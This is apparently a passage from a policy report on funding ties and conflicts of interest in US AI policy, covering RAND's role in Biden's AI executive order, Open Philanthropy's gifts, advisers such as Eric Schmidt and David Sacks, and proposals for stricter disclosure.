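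Biden signed the order on October 30. Days earlier, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND was helping the White House draft it, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz was relying on Brendan Bordelon's Politico article of December 16, 2023, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Bordelon had a recording of a meeting at which employees raised concerns about RAND's AI work. Two days after Bordelon's article, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) reported that some employees feared RAND was being used to put effective altruism's ideas into policy.

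Accounts of RAND's part in the order differ. In Cruz's summary of the article, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4, while a RAND spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) describes RAND as drafting "the final documents", which neither of the other accounts supports.

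### What section 4 required, and what Alstott had asked for

Section 4 covered the safety and security of AI. Its main requirements for companies concerned "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks (Federal Register, 2023). Biden used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department collect reports on them. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs), and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

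Until Commerce set its own thresholds, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and computing power. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would take a little under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

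*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) gave the Senate six recommendations six weeks before the executive order. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six".

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large training runs | Required reports on clusters, but set no security standard for them; planned identity checks and reports for foreign cloud customers only |
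| Make developers of the most powerful models protect them from theft, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Used the same threshold, but only required developers to report what protection they had |
| Have independent assessors review these models before, during and after training, with unsafe models held back | Required developers to report their own test results; gave nobody the power to hold a model back |
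| Create a safe harbour where companies and agencies can share safety problems | Created none in its rules for developers |
| Make gene-synthesis companies check their customers | Ordered a screening framework that included customer checks |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | Made the same framework a condition of federal research funding, not a general requirement |

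Cruz's claim is too strong. The order dealt with the subjects of five recommendations, usually in a weaker form, and had no equivalent of the safe harbour. It also left out licensing, which was the centre of Alstott's April plan. The closest match is the figure of 10²⁶, which Alstott described as several times more computation than any existing system had used. But the two texts differ on computing clusters. Alstott's example of a large cluster had 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision then common in training, so his cluster would have had about a tenth of the capacity that the order made reportable.

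The appearance of 10²⁶ in both the order and the testimony does not show who proposed it first. RAND may have suggested the number to the White House, or Alstott may have learned during the drafting that officials favoured it. Both may also have taken it from other researchers. Alstott and Matheny had worked on technology policy in the same White House until 2022, so a common outlook is to be expected. Dated drafts could settle the matter. Without them, the reporting that RAND sent text is better evidence of its influence than any resemblance between the order and the testimony.

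It is harder still to establish whether the money changed RAND's advice. About 40 aides already had Alstott's detailed licensing plan by the 19th of the month in which the first gift arrived, so he had probably started on it before the gift could have made much difference. He had also run research on AI and biosecurity for the intelligence agencies before he joined RAND. Good Ventures cites Matheny's earlier work as a reason for the gift, which suggests the foundation backed someone whose views it already knew. The money could still have increased RAND's influence by paying for more people to develop and promote those views.

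Bordelon put the objection in similar terms when Schreckinger interviewed him. As he understood it, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond naming an area to work on. But he said its grants were so large and widespread that think tanks found them hard to refuse, and experts who thought catastrophic risk was getting too much attention were reluctant to say so on the record. He did not estimate how many experts stayed silent, which would be hard to measure. He also said that even critics believed most effective altruists were sincere.

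Hiday answered that RAND "has strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". Matheny was more precise in an interview with Schneider, *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, where he said of RAND's paying sponsors that "they own the question. We own the results." The guidelines may well protect the results, but Bordelon's complaint was about the questions. With the Open Philanthropy gifts, Matheny himself could choose the questions, within a field that the foundation cared about.

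### How much money

Politico's October article gave a total of more than $15 million, counting the $5.5 million gift and another $10 million in May 2023 for biosecurity. Cruz's figure for the same year was $16 million, which matches the sum of the $5.5 million and another $10.5 million that Open Philanthropy lists under its work on AI risk.

The stated purposes suggest that the $10 million and the $10.5 million were separate gifts. Open Philanthropy's account of the larger sum mentions training, a graduate school, research on China and a fund for work on emerging technology, but not biosecurity. It may still have been one gift, which Politico rounded and described by one of its uses. If the gifts were separate, RAND received $26 million in 2023.

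| Gift | Date | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| $5.5 million | April 2023 | Training programme in technology policy; research fund |
| $10.5 million | 2023, by Cruz's count | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a China research centre |
| $2.5 million | 2024 | Training programme and research fund |
| $6 million | After July 2024 | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| $2.5 million | May 2025 | Training programme, research fund, graduate school and China centre |

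The later entries come from Open Philanthropy's notices of the 2024 gift and the $6 million gift, and from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). The five gifts total $27 million, excluding the biosecurity grant. The $6 million seems to have gone to Alstott's unit, since Cruz's letter names him as director of a RAND centre whose name is almost the same as the gift's title. That gift came well after the order, so it cannot have influenced his work on it.

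RAND takes in more than $350 million a year, so $16 million is less than 5 percent of its revenue. By that measure it depended far less on the foundation than CSET, Matheny's previous think tank, did. But most of RAND's income pays for work that clients have ordered, and a chief executive has more freedom in using $16 million of unconstrained money than the same amount in contracts. Matheny told Schneider that RAND had perhaps more unconstrained money than ever in absolute terms, thanks to foundations and a few especially ambitious government projects.

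### Seats at AI companies

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of Anthropic shares that lets it choose some of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called the trustees "financially disinterested" and said the arrangement was designed to insulate them from any financial stake in the company. Hiday described Matheny with the same phrase and said that RAND had reviewed his seat on the trust for potential conflicts.

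That answers the charge that Matheny stood to make money. It does not remove the conflict of interest, because a trustee has duties to the trust, and section 4 of the order regulated companies like Anthropic. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes an Anthropic notice that Matheny stepped down in December 2023 "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. He was therefore still a trustee when Biden signed the order. He left in the same month that Bordelon's second article appeared, but the notice gives no day, so it is unclear which came first.

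In a letter dated September 13, 2024, Cruz told Matheny "you are one of five members" of the trust, but Matheny had left about nine months earlier. Cruz cited Anthropic's September 2023 announcement, which names the original trustees and does not mention his departure. An organisation chart updated in November 2025 (Pasricha, 2025, *Anthropic*) still placed him with the trust. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

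Cruz had a stronger case with Tasha McCauley, an adjunct scientist at RAND who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. He overlooked that Luke Muehlhauser, who had recommended Open Philanthropy's gifts of $5.5 million and $10.5 million, was on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* records that Muehlhauser left the board in 2024. Nothing suggests that McCauley or Muehlhauser was involved in RAND's drafts, but a White House official weighing those drafts might have wanted to know about both ties.

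### What RAND had to tell the White House

Most of these ties were public before Biden signed the order. Open Philanthropy posted its gifts, Anthropic had named its trustees and Politico's October article had connected the two. But an official reading a RAND draft would have needed a reason to look for the ties, and would have had to search several websites to find them. Some officials had worked with Matheny and Alstott and may have known already. The public had no way of knowing how much of the order's text RAND had supplied until Bordelon's article.

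Alstott noted in his testimony that RAND discloses who paid for its published research, but that testimony "is not a research publication". RAND's policy therefore did not cover testimony or draft text for an executive order. Alstott described RAND as nonprofit and nonpartisan and did not name Open Philanthropy, and no Senate rule required him to.

No general federal rule requires a think tank to name its donors when it sends draft text to the White House. The House's disclosure rule applies only to witnesses, and the law on federal advisory committees covers only groups that the government sets up or manages to get advice. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 comes closest, because it treats contacts with White House staff about an executive order as lobbying. But it exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, and an employee who spends less than a fifth of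 their time on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist. Even organisations that register generally need not list donors who play no part in the lobbying.

A stricter duty might have applied to RAND because it manages four federally funded research centres. Federal contracting rules require such centres to avoid organisational conflicts of interest and to disclose their affairs fully to their sponsoring agency. It is not publicly known whether any of the drafting took place under the centres' contracts.

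An AI company that sent the White House the same text would be more likely to have registered lobbyists, and its stake would be obvious. RAND's name suggests neutral expertise, which is a reason to ask a think tank for more disclosure, whoever funds it.

RAND described its role as the ordinary think tank work of doing research and sharing it with policymakers. An AI researcher quoted by Politico, in a passage that Liberty Nation reproduces, thought RAND had turned from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation" by recommending key provisions itself instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. The distinction is hard to apply because think tanks exist partly to recommend policy, and an official who asks for help with AI safety may not yet have priorities precise enough to draft from. Still, it helps identify when disclosure matters most, since an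 official can check technical help against a goal already chosen but depends much more on the adviser's judgement when the adviser proposes the goal.

### Cruz's letter and the end of the order

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail by September 27, 2024. He wanted the names of everyone at RAND who had advised the government on the order before its release, and of anyone another organisation had paid to work there since January 2021. The answers would have filled much of the gap in the public record. In the same letter, Cruz made the broader accusation that RAND had helped the administration censor Americans and that section 4 was a plan to control speech. The reporting duties in section 4.2 concern computing power, security and tests for dangerous abilities. As a member of the minority, Cruz could not issue a subpoena on his own, and it is unclear whether RAND replied.

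President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which asks developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though the review is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity. Similar ideas returned under a president who had revoked the earlier order, which is another reason not to infer who wrote a document from its resemblance to another.

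Matheny was still running RAND in April 2026, when the Washington Examiner asked him for comment for its article on Buchanan's hiring. The article included no reply from him.

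## Advisory bodies and proposals for stricter disclosure

RAND's researchers sent text to the White House from outside the government. Formally appointed advisers, by contrast, come under federal ethics law. They usually have to tell an ethics official far more about their finances than a hearing witness tells Congress, though the public often sees little of what they disclose.

### Experts and representatives

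The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs groups of outsiders formally set up to advise the executive branch. It requires balanced membership and, in most cases, open meetings. What members must disclose about their finances depends on how the government appoints them.

Members chosen for their own expertise usually serve as special government employees, a status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. A criminal statute bars them from taking part in a "particular matter" that would affect their own financial interests. They file a financial report, usually confidential, which an ethics official checks for such interests. A member with a conflict can sell the asset, step aside from the matter or get a waiver. Officials may grant a waiver if the interest is too small to affect the member's work or, on an advisory committee, if the need for the member's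 expertise outweighs the conflict.

Other members openly represent an outside interest, such as a union or a chip company. They are not government employees, so the statute does not apply to them, and they normally file no financial report because their interests are assumed to be known. This depends on agencies classifying members correctly. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office found that some agencies had appointed people as representatives when they wanted those people's own expert judgement, which spared those people the review.

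Broad AI policy, such as how much the country should spend on research, may also fall outside the statute because it is not a "particular matter." In that case, an adviser who owns shares in AI companies can recommend more money for the field without a waiver.

### Eric Schmidt and the AI commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed Eric Schmidt to it. Schmidt chaired the commission until it closed in October 2021. In October 2022, CNBC reported that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies during that time. Five months after his appointment, for example, he invested in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI in freight logistics. Most of the investments came through venture firms that he or his family foundation had helped finance, so he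 may not have picked those companies himself.

The commission had unusual influence. Its leaders presented their final report to two House subcommittees in Schmidt, Work and colleagues' *Joint Written Testimony* (2021). The report recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI. The commission also drafted legislation, and Congress passed some sections word for word. The defence bill for 2023 included $75 million to carry out the commission's recommendations.

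People close to Schmidt told CNBC that he had disclosed the investments to the government in a private filing. EPIC, a privacy group, says the filing was 38 pages long, far longer than his fellow commissioners' filings, and the government withheld all of it when responding to a freedom-of-information request. Schmidt's biography on the commission's website did not mention the investments. His spokesperson said he had complied with every rule, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any. Walter Shaub, a former head of the Office of Government Ethics who was then at POGO, still called the situation "absolutely a conflict of interest."

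Schmidt's stakes in start-ups probably did not change the commission's advice. He had made his fortune at Google, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle also served on the commission, so its call for more AI funding was unsurprising. The filing would have been more useful for checking narrower recommendations, such as one for a programme whose likely suppliers included a company he part-owned.

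Schmidt (2023) gave the public somewhat more information on a later form for a House committee. He wrote that he had "numerous investments" and was a director, officer or adviser of companies "including but not limited to" four that he named, among them SandboxAQ and Rebellion Defense. The House rule does not cover investments, so he disclosed voluntarily that he had them, but members still could not tell which AI companies he had invested in.

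Four days after the commission closed, Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hired the commission's executive director and more than a dozen of its staff. The project discloses that Schmidt's charitable fund is its only source of money. A person close to him told CNBC that the project has no connection with his personal investments. But naming Schmidt as the donor doesn't reveal what he owns, and there is no sign that the 38-page filing has since become public.

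### David Sacks and the waivers

David Sacks, a co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. In that role, he chaired a presidential working group on digital assets and co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a federal advisory committee. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Exploits Rules to Keep Billionaire Crypto Bro in Admin*, he was a special government employee, so he did not need Senate confirmation or have to disclose his finances in full.

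On March 5, 2025, the White House counsel waived any conflict Sacks had over "particular matters of general applicability" concerning digital assets (The Lever, *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*). He could therefore work on rules for the whole industry. A second waiver covered AI. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) dates it to June, while the newspaper investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025) dates both waivers to March. According to the waivers, Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

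He and his firm sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, as Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR story that Michigan Public (2025) carried. Kathleen Clark, a professor of government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis.

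The waivers gave percentages instead of dollar amounts, which makes "not so substantial" hard to check. One percent of a billion-dollar fortune is $10 million. The number of AI holdings also depends on the definition, since many software firms now sell something they call AI. Loizos opens with Vultron, which calls itself an AI company. When it raised $22 million in July 2025, the start-up advertised that the White House AI adviser had co-founded its investor.

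Sacks denied any conflict. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that ethics officials had decided which AI investments he had to sell, and that government service had cost him money. His holdings alone do not show that they shaped his advice, since he may have invested because he already believed in AI.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics about the crypto waiver in a May 2025 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. In a second letter that September, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) asked whether Sacks had exceeded his 130 days. He left the post in March 2026 but still co-chairs the science and technology council, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. In that role, he advises the president under the same kind of rules that applied to Schmidt.

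### Proposals for stricter rules

Few of the main proposals were written with AI in mind. The Project On Government Oversight wants the Senate to adopt a version of the House's disclosure rule. Under such a rule, Jeff Alstott of RAND would have had to disclose RAND's federal funding for AI research when he testified at the September 2023 Senate hearing, but not its gifts from Open Philanthropy. The rule would not have covered the AI Insight Forums, because they were not hearings.

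Congress would have to add private American funders to the witness disclosure form to reveal those gifts. POGO proposes that witnesses report all foreign funding, whether or not it relates to the hearing, but its list does not include private American funders. If the form had covered them, Jason Matheny would have told the House Science Committee in June 2023 about the $5.5 million that RAND had received two months earlier. The form would need a minimum reportable amount because a large university has thousands of donors.

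A stricter disclosure rule would also need to cover funding that passes through intermediaries. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* describes groups that had not known OpenAI was behind their funding. Their staff could have filled in a disclosure form honestly without naming OpenAI.

POGO would also end the personal-capacity exception by making witnesses report their employer's ties regardless of how their invitation is worded. Under that rule, Asad Ramzanali, who wrote "N/A", would have had to report any federal AI grants that Vanderbilt held. Witnesses who broke the rule could not testify again. A lifetime ban seems too harsh for someone like Naz Durakoglu, who tried to correct her form but was turned down by the staff.

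Tim Stretton proposed banning fellows from working on issues in which their funders have an interest. The ban would have kept the 2023 AAAS cohort off AI bills if it covered donors as well as the organisation that pays the salary. A milder change would be to require the payer's main donors to be listed on the Senate form. The form would then have shown that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon and that five AI companies funded part of the AAAS cohort. This would come closer to the "full disclosure" that David Skaggs wanted.

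Publishing advisers' financial reports would make the most difference in the cases of Schmidt and Sacks. Shaub said Schmidt could have released his whole report, made his AI investments public or stopped investing while he was chairman. Publication might deter some wealthy experts from serving, though members of Congress and senior officials already disclose the value of their holdings in broad ranges. POGO has asked for agencies to post more waivers and recusal statements. Earlier attempts to go beyond disclosure had little success. In 2010 the House passed a bill against appointing advisory committee members with conflicts of interest, but the Senate did not. The same year President Obama barred registered lobbyists from advisory committees. Some of them sued, and in 2014 his administration let lobbyists serve again as representatives of outside groups.

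Congress could also pay for more experts of its own. Supporters have tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, and in 2019 House appropriators approved $6 million for it, but the final budget left the money out. Permanent staff would have weakened Craig Mundie's 2023 argument to AAAS that Congress would otherwise go without new AI specialists for a year. At Horizon's salary of $113,000, six such people would cost about $680,000 a year before benefits. Staff who hoped to work for an AI company next would still have a conflict of a kind, because they would want to stay on good terms with it.

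Disclosure proposals from people in the AI field mostly concern elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues that AI safety political action committees should name their donors. That would inform voters but would not add anything to witnesses' disclosure forms.

### Does disclosure improve advice?

All these proposals except the ban and the staffing plan assume that people make better use of advice when they know about the adviser's interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students saw several jars of coins briefly from a distance and estimated their value, with advice from other students who could study the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators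 that their advisers gained from high estimates.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested $20.16 when the estimator did not know about this incentive and $24.16 when the estimator did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but only by about half of the extra $4. They ended up worse off than estimators who did not know, and their advisers earned more. The researchers suggested that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and that some felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

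Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could penalise the adviser. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), found that people often felt pressure to follow advice they had just learned to distrust, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and advisers were more likely to turn it down if they would have to disclose it.

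Hearings probably discourage exaggeration more than the coin-jar experiments did, because witnesses have reputations, many hope to be invited back, and a rival may be sitting at the same table. But a senator cannot check afterwards whether a warning about engineered pandemics was exaggerated, whereas the coins in a jar can be counted. If the laboratory results apply to hearings at all, they support having committee staff list each witness's ties in the members' briefing papers beforehand, rather than relying on the witness to mention them. They also support some penalty, though perhaps a lighter one than POGO's. Matheny's departure from Anthropic's trust, which the company said was meant to pre-empt conflicts, resembles the choice in *Nothing to Declare*. Press attention may have had the same effect on him as a duty to disclose.

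### The attacks on groups linked to Anthropic's allies

Opponents of AI regulation have cited funding ties to attack AI safety advocates. In October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, alleged that some advocates were acting in their own interests or those of billionaire backers. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups called this intimidation and that several leaders would speak only anonymously. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 super PACs with industry money were saying that safety groups favoured Anthropic. Two major donors, Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had been early investors in the company. Coefficient Giving declined to comment.

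The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, followed in June with *The $43 Billion Machine*, which claimed that donors around effective altruism and Anthropic had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that the second figure is projected from the founders' reported shares in Anthropic and that their pledge names no recipients. The group's press release said about $6 billion had gone to Democrats and left-wing causes, but the report counts $611 million in political giving. Coefficient is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

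In September, Kevin Bass made a broad accusation against what he called the "Anthropic Network" and called for a congressional investigation. Bass (2026) wrote that Moskovitz's Anthropic stock had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, was therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". Even if his unverified figures are right, they do not show that Anthropic pays METR's staff. The chain he describes leads from Anthropic's shares to a foundation, and from there to the groups the foundation funds.

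The chain still describes a real conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. A group could meet that test even if its largest donor held Anthropic shares. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a more careful version of the argument, pointing to shared board members, former AI company staff and common funders among self-described independent evaluators. Such ties are worth disclosing, but they do not show which policies a group will favour. Strict rules could benefit a donor with Anthropic shares by burdening Anthropic's rivals, or hurt that donor by slowing Anthropic down.

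Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, also criticized the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters in newsrooms. The centre's entry in Manifund's public grants database, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, shows that Coefficient gave $23.1 million of the roughly $26 million the centre has received. Tarbell says its donors have no say over what its reporters publish. Open Philanthropy had earlier rejected the charge that it spreads gloom about technology, telling Fortune (2025) that AI has "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth.

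These replies do not rule out influence through selection. A foundation, or a company that sponsors a fellowship, can choose which existing views get offices and press staff without changing anyone's mind. Disclosure lets readers take this into account, but it cannot settle whether the funded view is correct. For example, knowing who paid for a test of whether a model can help make a weapon is a poor substitute for checking the result.

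The accusers often applied the standard to only one side. Sacks complained about other people's billionaire backers while he held a waiver for his own AI investments. The New York Post's article on the Bull Moose report, which Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called deceptive, quoted the head of Build American AI, a group that Transformer says almost certainly has undisclosed donors. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it turns into law. The ties are still real, and the safety side also keeps some of its funding secret. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates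 Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Transformer found the group's political network less open about its donors than Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC on the other side. Transformer, a Tarbell publication that depends largely on Coefficient's money, was criticising its funder's political allies.
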